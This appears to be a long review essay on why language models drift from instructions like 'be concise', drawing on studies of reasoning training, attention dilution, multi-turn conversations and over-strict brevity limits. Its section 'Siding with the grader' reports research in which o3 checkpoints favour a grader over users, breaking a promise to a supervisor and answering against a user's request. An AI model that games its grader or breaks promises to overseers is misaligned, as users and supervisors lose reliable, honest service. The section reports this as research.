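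Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, make the strongest case that it does. They added one to three checkable constraints, such as a 500-word limit, to 420 maths problems. The best of 23 open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint in only 51% of cases. They then trained several models to see what reasoning training changes. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

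| Training | Met every constraint | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitating long reasoning | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a format reward | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Maths accuracy more than doubled in the third row while adherence halved, but this is by far the clearest of the four cases. In the other three models, the changes were fewer than ten problems out of 420, and none of those models had initially met every constraint more than 10% of the time. The main reward was given only for correct answers, so it did not encourage the model to keep following constraints. Adding a small reward for using the markers that separate reasoning from answer removed most of the drop in adherence.

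Fu and colleagues suspect that distance is part of the problem, since long reasoning puts thousands of tokens between the instruction and the answer. In their data, adherence fell as the reasoning got longer, but this is weak evidence because harder problems also need longer reasoning. A better test kept the problems fixed and lengthened the reasoning by appending the word "Wait" whenever a small model tried to stop. The more often this happened, the fewer constraints the answers met.

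Repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning had the opposite effect. Qwen3-32B then met all of them in 59% of cases instead of 44%, although its share of correct answers fell from 70% to 64%. That fits the distance explanation, but repeating an instruction also emphasizes it, which could explain the improvement too.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Fails* that prompting models to reason can weaken instruction following, even without any additional training. They told 14 models to reason step by step before doing the IFEval tasks, and 13 did worse. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. The drop was much smaller for models with built-in reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without its reasoning mode and 90.2% with it, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek's V3.

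The researchers also measured attention, the weight that the network gives to each earlier token as it computes the next one. After reasoning, the constraint usually received less weight while the model wrote its answer. Part of this drop is automatic, because attention weights add up to 1 and reasoning adds tokens that share the total. But in the small Qwen model they examined, the drop was larger on average when reasoning had made adherence worse.

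Unlike Fu and colleagues, Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between reasoning length and adherence. Perhaps a short writing task never requires enough reasoning to put the instruction far from the answer, whereas competition maths does.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. Li and colleagues read more than 1,500 cases and found that reasoning helped with exact formats and unusual word requirements. It hurt when the model planned the content and overlooked a simple limit, or added a helpful-seeming explanation that broke one. Exceeding a word limit was a common failure. In another experiment, models reviewed their first answers and revised them if necessary. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 74.3%, compared with 63.6% without reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 92.1%. The smallest models did worse, presumably because they were poor at finding their own mistakes.

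Other results are also evidence against a general conflict between reasoning and instruction following. For example, the reasoning models o3-mini and GPT-5 mini did well on System-IFEval. But they differ from models such as GPT-4o in much more than reasoning, so their scores don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded constraint following in models that reasoned before answering. A model trained this way from the base version of Llama 3.1 scored 54.1% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% for Tülu 3, which comes from the same base. The two models had different training histories, but the result at least shows that a model can learn to reason and follow instructions together. The losses that Fu and colleagues measured probably came less from reasoning itself than from a reward that ignored the instructions.

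### Dropping a trained convention

To follow an instruction such as "no bullet points", a model must give up something that it was trained to treat as good writing. In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this by listing conventions in widely used fine-tuning data and writing instructions that reverse them. The 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, require responses such as deliberate typing errors, wrong answers and code without comments. In one, the model must give ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without using a numbered list, a bulleted list or several paragraphs.

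In the English results, the column headings for formatting and for code without comments appear to be swapped. The benchmark has 41 English questions on formatting and 99 on code, and the published overall scores add up only if the low scores listed under formatting come from the 99 code questions. Those scores are 73% for GPT-5, 58% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, and 22% for its ordinary version.

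If the headings are switched, GPT-5 scored 84% on formatting, and Qwen3-235B scored 80% with reasoning and 85% without. All the models then fall between 62% and 86%, so the models of 2025 would have failed a plain formatting request between one time in seven and two times in five. Avoiding lists would be one of the easier requests to follow, and leaving comments out of code would be much harder.

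Reasoning helped across all eight types. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54% in English and 71% in Chinese, while the ordinary version scored 40% and 43%. These are separately trained models, but Doubao 1.6, a ByteDance model whose reasoning can be switched on and off, also did best with it on. The ordinary Qwen3-235B ranked fifth on IFEval but only fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*, so a good score on familiar constraints is weak evidence that a model will give up a habit on request.

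The benchmark has no instruction type for brevity. A request for a short answer also differs from a request for typing errors, because the training data surely contains some short answers that people liked.

### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to satisfy the grader, the program or model that scores its replies. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that aims to satisfy users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

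They made two versions of each copy by training it further on thousands of invented documents. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and users who prefer double ones. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Both versions then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

grader gap = rate of single quotes when only the grader wants them − rate when only users want them

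A positive gap means the model follows the grader rather than the users. The researchers repeated the test for two other coding habits, and with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law in place of the users.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early copies to the late ones, whichever party the grader was compared with. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. The balance between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed relatively little.

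The same method gave a starker result in one test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, the late copy broke its promise 87% of the time. With the two preferences swapped, it did so 9% of the time. The early copy broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

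These tests don't show that later training makes a model ignore "be concise". No system prompt or user asked for a coding style, so the model had to recall the preferences from its extra training. The "users" were developers around the world, described in general terms, rather than a person making a request in the chat. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and note that a model might think about graders during coding tasks but, in ordinary conversation, rely on a sense of what satisfies users.

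*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account of the study, gives an example that is closer to an ignored instruction. A user asks a late copy of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should please the grader and answers "4". The researchers picked this transcript for illustration, so it shows that this can happen but is not evidence that it is common.

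If a finished chat model had the same tendency, how it followed style instructions would depend on what it had learned about graders. A model that had learned that a program checks word limits would keep to "at most 100 words", even if its usual answers were much longer. "Be concise" sets no limit for a program to check, so the same model would write whatever length it had learned that graders prefer.

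## How other text in the context weakens the instruction

Training sets how much weight a model tends to give its system prompt, but the same model can follow "be concise" in one conversation and ignore it in another. The context may also contain pasted documents, dozens of other rules and thousands of words of the model's own replies, any of which can weaken the two-word instruction.

### A shrinking share of attention

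Information moves between tokens through attention. Each of the network's many attention heads gives every earlier token a score, s, and converts the scores into weights:

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) ÷ Σ exp(sₖ)

The head then combines information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. Because the weights add up to 1, each new token slightly reduces the weight on the others.

For example, if the instruction has 20 tokens and one attention head gives each of them 20 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they count as much as 400 ordinary tokens. With n ordinary tokens also in the context, the instruction gets 400 ÷ (400 + n) of that head's attention.

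| Other tokens in the context | Instruction's share of attention |
|---|---|
| 500 | 44% |
| 2,000 | 17% |
| 20,000 | 2% |

The attention head scores the instruction above the other text by the same margin in every row. The instruction's share of attention falls only because the context contains more text, an effect known as dilution.

This account is incomplete, because training can teach a head to give distant text a higher score. Weights grow exponentially with scores, so a moderate increase is enough. A 20-to-1 preference requires a score lead of about 3.0. To keep 44% of the attention among 20,000 other tokens, the head would need an 800-to-1 preference, a lead of 6.7. Models do learn to retrieve distant text. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026), six recent models correctly restated a numerical rule from 50 turns earlier every time they were asked.

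Attention weight is also a poor measure of influence. Trained models often give a lot of weight to the first token and to punctuation, even when these tokens carry no information specific to the prompt. A head can therefore attend heavily to the system prompt but get little information from it.

### How a prompt's influence fades

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured influence more directly. The method gives a model two different prompts, each followed by exactly the same text, and compares the hidden states at the same point in that text. Any difference must come from the prompts. For a network with L layers and prompts of at most P tokens, Xiang proved that the difference after t tokens is no larger than

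C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) ÷ t

where C depends on the network but not on P or t. The division by t reflects dilution, since the prompt occupies a fixed number of positions in a growing text. The logarithm comes from an indirect route. Tokens soon after the prompt absorb some of its information, and later tokens can read it from them. This relayed part is an average over all earlier positions. Averaging quantities that shrink like 1/t gives something that shrinks like (ln t)/t, so each layer after the first can add one factor of ln t.

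The bound approaches zero as the text grows, but C is so large in trained networks that the bound is informative only when the text is far longer than a real conversation. In one small model, the text would have to be more than ten million times as long as the prompt.

Xiang's measurements are more informative about realistic lengths. In models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the difference beyond the first layers shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−0.55) to t^(−0.7), where t is the length of the text. With an exponent of −0.6, the difference falls to a quarter when the text becomes ten times as long. It shrank more slowly in untrained networks of the same design, because their early tokens relayed the prompt's information more effectively. None of the trained models had been through chat training, which might change the rate.

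To test whether extra attention to the system prompt changes behaviour, Xiang also raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens in two small Qwen2.5 chat models. The models were instructed in the system prompt to answer only in French and had to write 2,048 tokens. The share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and from 84% to between 94% and 100% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

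In eight-turn conversations with a user who wrote in English, the larger model kept to French throughout in 25 of 32 conversations without the boost and in 29 with the stronger of two boosts, a difference too small to rule out chance. In the single long outputs, the extra attention also made the larger model write about the instruction itself more often. The share of outputs that did so in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

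A constant boost in attention to the instruction worked about as well as one that grew with the text to offset dilution. The tests therefore suggest that these small models gave the instruction too little attention, but they don't show that the growing context was the reason. Mu and colleagues tried a similar technique on their fine-tuned Llama models and saw little improvement on their system-prompt benchmarks.

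Some effects of a prompt last because they appear in the generated text, which the model then continues. Xiang let base models write freely from pairs of prompts, then trained a simple classifier to tell from a short stretch of the output which prompt had produced it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in detail, wording or genre, but it still identified the prompt's language more than 80% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A text that begins in French tends to continue in French, even if the prompt no longer has much direct influence. Similarly, after a request for brevity, short early replies might help keep later ones short.

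### Earlier replies as examples

After ten turns, the context contains ten examples of the assistant's replies. A language model continues patterns, so if those replies are long, another long reply becomes more likely, regardless of the instructions in the system prompt.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) measured this effect by comparing conversations with and without the model's earlier replies, keeping the user's messages in both. The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4.5 search 150 real conversations for turns where a model had relied too much on its earlier replies. It flagged about 14% of the turns, only some of which the researchers checked by hand. In one flagged turn, the user had introduced a new location into a story, and the model confused it with the previous one.

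*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) states the effect as an inequality for conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit:

p(correct | user's messages and earlier replies) < p(correct | user's messages alone)

The inequality holds on average, but not in every conversation. The likely reason is that each earlier reply contains the model's interpretation of the task, and the model continues to rely on it after the user has corrected it. According to the same paper, leaving out the earlier replies recovers much of the lost accuracy. However, doing so also shortens the context, so this comparison can't separate the effects of imitation and dilution.

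A comparison by Mu and colleagues comes closer to separating dilution from the effect of examples in the assistant's turns. Half of their distractor cases present unrelated worked examples as separate user and assistant turns, and the other half put them all in one user message. The examples were generally more distracting as separate turns. For their best fine-tuned Llama model, adding more examples made the test harder only in that format. Both formats contain similar amounts of text, so dilution should weaken the system prompt about equally in each. Placing the examples in the assistant's own turns therefore seems to matter.

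Good examples can also help a model follow an instruction. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, scores stayed largely stable as the number of turns increased. The researchers had checked the earlier assistant turns for errors, and these already followed the user's constraints. The paper suggests that models imitated those turns.

If brevity works the same way, the first few replies matter a great deal, because they serve as examples that support "be concise" if they are short and weaken it if they are long. A single detailed answer that a user asked for could also lengthen the replies after it. A direct test would vary only the length of the earlier replies and keep the system prompt and questions fixed. None of these studies did that, so for brevity the effect remains an inference from other tasks.

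Models can also keep following an instruction after the user withdraws it. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested conversations in which users add, change and withdraw constraints. Llama 3.1 8B continued to apply a withdrawn constraint about 11% of the time. Both the old instruction and the replies that obeyed it were still in the context.

In a second test, the researchers added an up-to-date list of the rules to every request. When the list contained only the rules in force, the model applied withdrawn rules 15% of the time, close to the 13% without a list. When the list also contained the withdrawn rules, under a heading with an instruction not to follow them, the rate rose to 38%. Mentioning a rule can therefore make a model more likely to follow it.

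### What happens over many turns

Varshney and Yadav also measured how often Llama 3.1 8B followed the constraints still in force. Over 240 conversations of four to eight turns, it satisfied 79% of them, with the rate falling from 88.7% at the first turn to 65.3% at the eighth. This drop overstates the effect of length alone, because the first message contained one or two constraints and later messages could bring the total to three. The model is also small and dates from 2024.

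*Drift No More?* (2025) gives an example in which two models had to rewrite the same passage in 100 to 130 words at every turn. GPT-4.1 stayed within the range throughout. Llama 3.1 8B exceeded it on the second and third turns, then met it again after a reminder on the fourth, so it was able to follow the limit. A single example can't show how often such drift occurs.

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) ran much longer conversations. They extracted constraints such as "Don't use any pronouns" from real chats and removed those that models satisfy by default or that AI judges can't assess consistently. Simulated users then asked 50 everyday questions in a row, and an AI judge checked every reply. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the last, both on average across eleven models and for the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

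| Constraints | Average drop | Drop for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the first turn | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, from the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added over time | 63% | 40% |
| Added and replaced at random | 27% | up to 12% |

The third row combines two effects, because the first turn has one constraint and the last has three. The software also dropped the oldest text when a conversation exceeded a model's context window, which could have removed the original constraint from some of the longest conversations.

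In conversations where a new constraint replaced the old one every five or ten turns, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level after each replacement, even at turn 41. Models can therefore follow an instruction they have just received despite a long context and dozens of earlier replies that don't follow it. Most of the earlier replies probably didn't, because the researchers had removed constraints that models satisfy by default. How recent an instruction is seems to matter more than the length of the context or the example set by earlier replies. However, accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than after the first turn, so the accumulated text may make models stop following a new instruction sooner.

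Tests of stronger models over shorter conversations show little or no decline. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,245 conversations of four to ten user turns. Each conversation contained one to three constraints that a program could check, and only the final reply was scored. The models met only 37.5% of the individual constraints on average, because many were deliberately awkward, such as placing a keyword at an exact position. But the rate did not change with conversation length, and models followed constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final reply.

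Two features of this test may hide a decline. First, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the earlier replies when the benchmark was built, so, unlike in *SEQUOR*, a weak model never had its own failures in the context. Second, Xu and colleagues kept only conversations in which the model that wrote those replies satisfied every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. That would have removed any conversation too long or confusing for a strong model.

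Zhu and Yuan tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, with one standing rule per conversation. For example, a user asks for exactly three bullet points in every reply, then asks questions that invite longer answers. A reply passed if it followed the rule and did what the latest message asked. The average pass rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. GPT-5.4 went from 100% to 96%, but that is a difference of one reply out of 25.

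Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than the others, falling from 64% to 54%. It was already failing often at turn 3, so most of its failures can't be due to the length of the conversation. The same model had the best score in Xu and colleagues' test of checkable constraints, which is a reason not to rank models by a single benchmark.

For each failure, the researchers also copied the conversation and asked the model to restate the rule instead of answering the next question. In 70 of 79 cases (88.6%), the model restated the rule it had just broken. Gemini accounted for 47 of the failures, but the share was still 84% without it. A model that writes 300 words under a 100-word limit can therefore probably still retrieve the limit from its context.

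In a further test, conversations with the other six models ran to turn 50. The models passed 94.4% of cases at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50, a drop of three replies out of 72 from turn 12 to turn 50. They passed 79% of the cases with numerical rules at turn 50, and all five failures involved counting something within the reply. The models that failed may have miscounted rather than given the rule too little weight.

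Failures may also make further failures more likely. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested models in conversations that continue until the model has failed three times in a row. GPT-5 lasted about 19 turns on average. It followed every instruction on 73% of turns overall, but on only 29% of turns straight after a failure. The model could be imitating its own bad replies. But the stopping rule also lowers the second figure, because every conversation ends with three failures in a row, and a difficult constraint that stays in force for several turns can cause repeated failures.

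None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.1. The closest evidence comes from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and similar models, which mostly kept following their instructions for about ten turns. The large early declines occurred in small or older models. There is less evidence on 50-turn conversations, but it suggests that some decline remains. All the tests placed their constraints mainly in user messages, and the older chat models compared earlier followed constraints less reliably when those constraints were in the system message.

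### Competition among instructions

"Be concise" is often one of many rules in a system prompt. If a model follows each of n rules with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ. If p is 95%, the model follows every rule in 60% of replies when there are ten rules, and in 36% when there are twenty. A developer who adds rules will see more replies break at least one, even though the model in this example still follows each rule, including "be concise", 95% of the time.

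Xu and colleagues found roughly this pattern with small numbers of constraints. When a conversation had a single constraint, 33.4% of replies met it. Only 20.5% of replies met both of two constraints, and 12.5% met all of three, while the share of individual constraints met stayed between 33% and 40%. If each constraint had an independent 40% chance of being met, about 16% of replies would meet both of two constraints and 6% would meet all of three. The real figures are higher, probably because successes cluster among the stronger models and the easier constraints.

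The same benchmark has a second set of tasks with instructions more like "be concise", such as those on tone, persona and audience. AI judges assessed most of these. Models met 90.6% of individual requirements, but tasks had nearly seven each on average, and the share of replies that met all of them fell from 75.7% for tasks with one to three requirements to 28.3% for tasks with 15 to 20. These averages include Claude Opus 4.6, so meeting many requirements at once was still a problem in 2026.

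Rules can also interfere with one another. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) asked models to write Python code that followed up to six style rules, one of which limited the number of characters per line. When this was the only rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 followed it 97% of the time. With five other rules present, these rates fell to 20% and 2%. If the rules did not affect one another, the rates would have stayed about the same.

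Some of the other rules may have made lines longer, which would have made it difficult to follow both those rules and the limit. In the same way, "be concise" is harder to follow when the system prompt also asks for sources, a safety warning and a suggested next step, because each of these makes the reply longer. A rule to always reply in French would add far less length.

In 2025, Mu and colleagues tested larger numbers of rules in a system prompt. They took the prompt of a real text-adventure game and added 1 to 20 rules, each requiring specific text under a certain condition. They sent user messages that triggered the rules and checked the replies with simple functions. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini all followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew, though o3-mini did particularly well compared with the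 others.

The test contained no conflicting instructions, attacks or long documents, so the number of rules alone was enough to cause the failures. Following these rules may be harder than following most style instructions, because the model has to recognise when each rule applies, whereas "be concise" applies to every reply. The real system prompts the researchers collected contained about five pass-or-fail rules on average.

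Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 required keywords. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models' performance stayed stable up to a certain number of keywords, then declined more sharply. This suggests that a strong model may tolerate another ten rules until it gets close to its limit. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), which measured GPT-4o mini in detail, reports that when given too many instructions, the model skips individual requirements, mixes up what belongs with what, or writes plausible text that no longer does the task.

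### Instructions that clash

A model can't follow every instruction in its context if some contradict each other. Anthropic found such contradictions in its own use of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes a single request that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The context combines the system prompt, project guidance files, reusable instructions for particular tasks and the user's message. The conflicting instructions came from different places, and each may have made sense to the person who wrote it.

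Anthropic says Claude can usually work out what the user wants, but has to think more carefully to do so. The company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. It replaced a rule to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line, with an instruction to match the surrounding code, including how densely it is commented. The result shows that much of a long prompt can be unnecessary, but coding tests may not detect changes in writing style, so we can't conclude that a shorter prompt makes "be concise" work better.

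Conflicts between instructions about length are harder to notice. If a prompt contains both "be concise" and "explain your reasoning fully", a user who sees a long answer may conclude that the model ignored the first instruction, when it was following the second. Giving one source's instructions priority can settle some conflicts between a developer and a user, but it doesn't help when both instructions come from the same system prompt.

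### The start or the end of the context

A system prompt normally comes first, so it gets further from each new reply as the conversation grows. In the single-head example, moving the instruction to the end would make no difference, since 20 tokens among 20,000 others get 2% of the attention wherever they are. Position matters only if the model has learned to treat nearby text differently. Xiang saw the first layer of a small model begin to favour recent tokens partway through training.

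Anthropic also reports that earlier Claude models could be more likely to follow instructions at the end of the context than at the start, and sometimes needed instructions repeated. Claude Code's system prompt therefore repeated some instructions from its tool descriptions. Anthropic has since deleted the repetitions, but it gives no figures and doesn't say that an instruction's position has stopped mattering for newer models.

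Experiments on position don't all agree. In *SEQUOR*, compliance recovered after each replacement, which suggests that models follow recent instructions better, whereas Xu and colleagues found no such advantage within ten turns. The models and conversation lengths differ, so the results could both be right. A strong model may follow instructions at the start and end of a short conversation equally well, but follow those at the end of a long one better. The middle may be a worse position than the start. Zhu and Yuan note that earlier research on long contexts found that models have more trouble using information there than near the beginning or end.

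For models from GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's interface now puts the contents of its "instructions" setting after the list of input messages, according to the company's *Using GPT-6.2*. If a developer enters "be concise" there, the instruction comes after the user's latest message, close to where the reply begins.

In the guide, OpenAI explains the change in terms of caching rather than adherence. Caching lets the software reuse earlier computation, but only for the part of a sequence that has stayed the same from its beginning, which excludes instructions at the end. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put reusable instructions in a developer message at the start of the input.

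For a standing instruction such as "be concise", this advice favours the position that is cheaper but further from the reply. OpenAI gives no figures on how the two positions affect adherence. A developer who moves an application to GPT-6.2 without changing the prompt may still see reply length change, because the instruction is now in a different position. The new model also writes more concisely by default, so the developer can't tell from a comparison with the old model how much of the change comes from position. To find out, the developer would have to run GPT-6.2 on the same conversations with the instruction in each position.

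## When a brevity instruction is applied too strongly

A model can follow a request for brevity so closely that its work gets worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the best-documented case, a line the company added to its programming assistant's system prompt in April 2026 and removed four days later.

### Four days in April

While preparing Claude Code for a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used training, interface changes and the system prompt to try to reduce the amount of text the model produced. The line added to the prompt limited "text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and "final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail". A tool call is a step in which the model reads a file, runs a command or edits code, and a single task can take dozens.

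Anthropic tested the change for several weeks and found no drop in scores on the evaluations it ran. It released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating complaints about Claude Code's quality, the company removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 with the line included, and Anthropic removed it in the 20 April release.

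The brevity line can't explain the earlier complaints, which began in early March. Anthropic traced those to a lower default setting for reasoning effort and a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and had fixed both by 10 April. The main evidence against the line is therefore the one evaluation.

Anthropic says the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but doesn't say which changes. Removing a line shows its effect only alongside the rest of that prompt, and the same line might be harmless in a different one. The line also contained two limits, and Anthropic doesn't report testing them separately. The company gives no margin of error for the 3% drop. Testing many lines on many evaluations will produce some drops by chance, though chance is a less likely explanation when the drop appears in two models.

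The case shows how easily developers can miss a small loss in testing. Suppose a model completes 80% of coding tasks and a new line in the prompt lowers this to 77%. With a standard significance test and separate sets of tasks, a developer would need about 2,900 tasks per prompt version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number, but most developers who add "be concise" to a prompt test it on far fewer.

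### When the limit removes the working

Writing out a plan or calculation can help a model with what it writes next, and a brevity instruction can remove this help by limiting the length of the reply. The risk is greater for models that reason in the reply itself than for those that reason separately.

In Claude Code, the model decides at each step whether to reason separately, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026). When it doesn't, its notes between tool calls may be the only record of why it changed a file. A 25-word limit on those notes could then remove information that the model needs ten steps later. That limit had no exception for tasks that require more detail, although the limit on final replies did.

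Anthropic doesn't offer or test this explanation. The March bug gives it some indirect support, because that bug also removed text that later steps relied on. In sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, the software kept deleting the model's older reasoning. Claude continued working but became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

Writing out the working can also lower accuracy. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* evaluated 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of these problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters were on average more accurate than those with more than 70 billion. The study then tested three small and four large models on the 115 problems, with and without a length limit of 50 words for mathematics and 10 words for reading comprehension.

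The limit raised the large models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered the small models' from 84.4% to 81.3%. The table shows the small models' lead in percentage points, so a negative number means the large models did better.

| Benchmark | Small models' lead, no limit | Small models' lead, with limit |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and technology) | 27.3 | −15.9 |
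| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 23.5 | 24.3 |

The paper attributes the improvement to a reduction in "overthinking", in which the large models elaborated on simple problems and introduced errors. In a third condition, the prompt allowed only the final answer, and accuracy fell in both groups, which suggests that a little working was useful. Under the ordinary limit, the large models still wrote a median of 78 tokens, enough for a few lines of arithmetic.

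The result is weaker than it looks, because the study used problems on which large models had done badly with one particular prompt. Some of those failures probably came from quirks of that prompt, so another wording might have helped even without a length limit, but the study didn't test this. Long replies also give a program more chances to extract the wrong number as the answer, which could make shorter replies look more accurate than they are. The paper describes its reduction in the gap as an upper bound, since the large models were chosen partly for their tendency to overthink.

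The study also didn't test the limit on the other 92.3% of problems. A gain of 26.3 points on 7.7% of problems adds about 2 points to overall accuracy. If the limit lowered the large models' accuracy on the remaining problems by 2.2 points, it would cancel that gain. The models are also fairly old, and they answered without a separate reasoning stage. The study is decent evidence that long working sometimes lowers accuracy, but it doesn't support adding a 50-word limit to every prompt.

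### When the limit removes a correction

Some questions contain a mistake that a good reply must correct. *Phare* (2025) is a benchmark from Giskard, a Paris company that tests AI models. Its hallucination tests, in English, French and Spanish, measure whether a model presents false content as true, refutes false claims such as conspiracy theories, and uses tools correctly when a request is imperfect. Human annotators reviewed the test cases, according to Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*.

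The company Giskard compared instructions such as "answer this question briefly" with neutral wording. Most of the models it tested gave false information more often when told to be brief. The largest drop in "hallucination resistance" was 20%, according to a Giskard passage quoted by the technology news site DIGIT. The Decoder, another news site, reports that Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini were among the models that did much worse, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed.

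Press accounts disagree about Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Decoder counts it among the stable models, but other coverage reports that it fell from 84% to 64% and GPT-4o from 74% to 63%. If those figures are right, the 20% drop is in percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the models most affected.

According to GovTech, Giskard's explanation is that a short answer leaves no room to acknowledge a false premise and refute it. That may be true for a conspiracy theory with many parts, but many corrections are short. Asked "Briefly, why did Thomas Edison invent the telephone?", a model could reply, "He didn't; Alexander Graham Bell patented it in 1876." This nine-word correction is probably shorter than an invented reason would be.

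Lack of space therefore can't be the whole explanation. A model may also have learned to treat a request for a brief answer as a request for a direct one, and answering this question directly means accepting that Edison invented the telephone. The stable results for the two Claude models fit this account, since they show that a model can be brief and still resist false claims. Training could therefore reduce the problem without making answers longer. All the models named here are old, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

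The two studies tested different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A school mathematics problem usually states everything the model needs, and the right answer is a number, so extra text adds little once the model has worked it out. A question with a false premise needs a correction that its wording doesn't ask for, so the shortest adequate answer is longer than the question suggests. BoolQ also fits this pattern, because the model has to combine several sentences of a passage before it can say yes or no. But BoolQ had the tighter 10-word limit, so the study doesn't show whether the task or the limit was responsible for the result.

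The studies also differ in design. Phare tested for false claims using questions meant to provoke them, while the brevity study selected problems that long-winded models were already failing. Each study tested cases where its effect was most likely to appear, and neither measured the average effect of "be concise" on the mix of questions a real product receives.

One way to reconcile the results is to compare the limit with the length the task needs. If the shortest adequate answer takes 40 words and the model would normally write 200, it can meet a 100-word limit by removing padding. If the shortest adequate answer takes 150 words, the same limit forces the model to omit something the reader needs. With "be concise", the model can in principle adjust the length to each question, but it can answer too briefly when a simple-looking question needs a complicated answer.

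### When the rule meets an exception

People usually write an instruction with a typical case in mind. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* gives an example from code review, where a developer who wants to avoid a long list of trivial complaints asks the model to "only report high-severity issues". Opus 5 may follow the instruction literally and report less. It has to judge how severe each problem is before mentioning it, and if it mistakes a serious bug for a minor one, the developer won't learn about the bug. Anthropic recommends asking for every issue and filtering the list in a separate pass.

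Better instruction following can make such problems more common. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, says that earlier models interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, while Opus 4.7 takes them literally, so old prompts can produce unexpected results. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* likewise describes that model as interpreting prompts literally and thoroughly. A developer who wanted about 120 words may have written "never more than 50 words" because the old model then produced about 120, but a model that follows instructions more closely will keep to 50.

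Saved preferences carry the same risk from one conversation to another. Many chat apps store notes about a user and place them in the system prompt of later conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models ignored such notes when they were irrelevant. Each test combined a question with 4 to 16 notes. In 200 of the 500 tests, the notes came from other areas of the user's life and had no bearing on the question. An AI judge scored how much they had distorted the reply.

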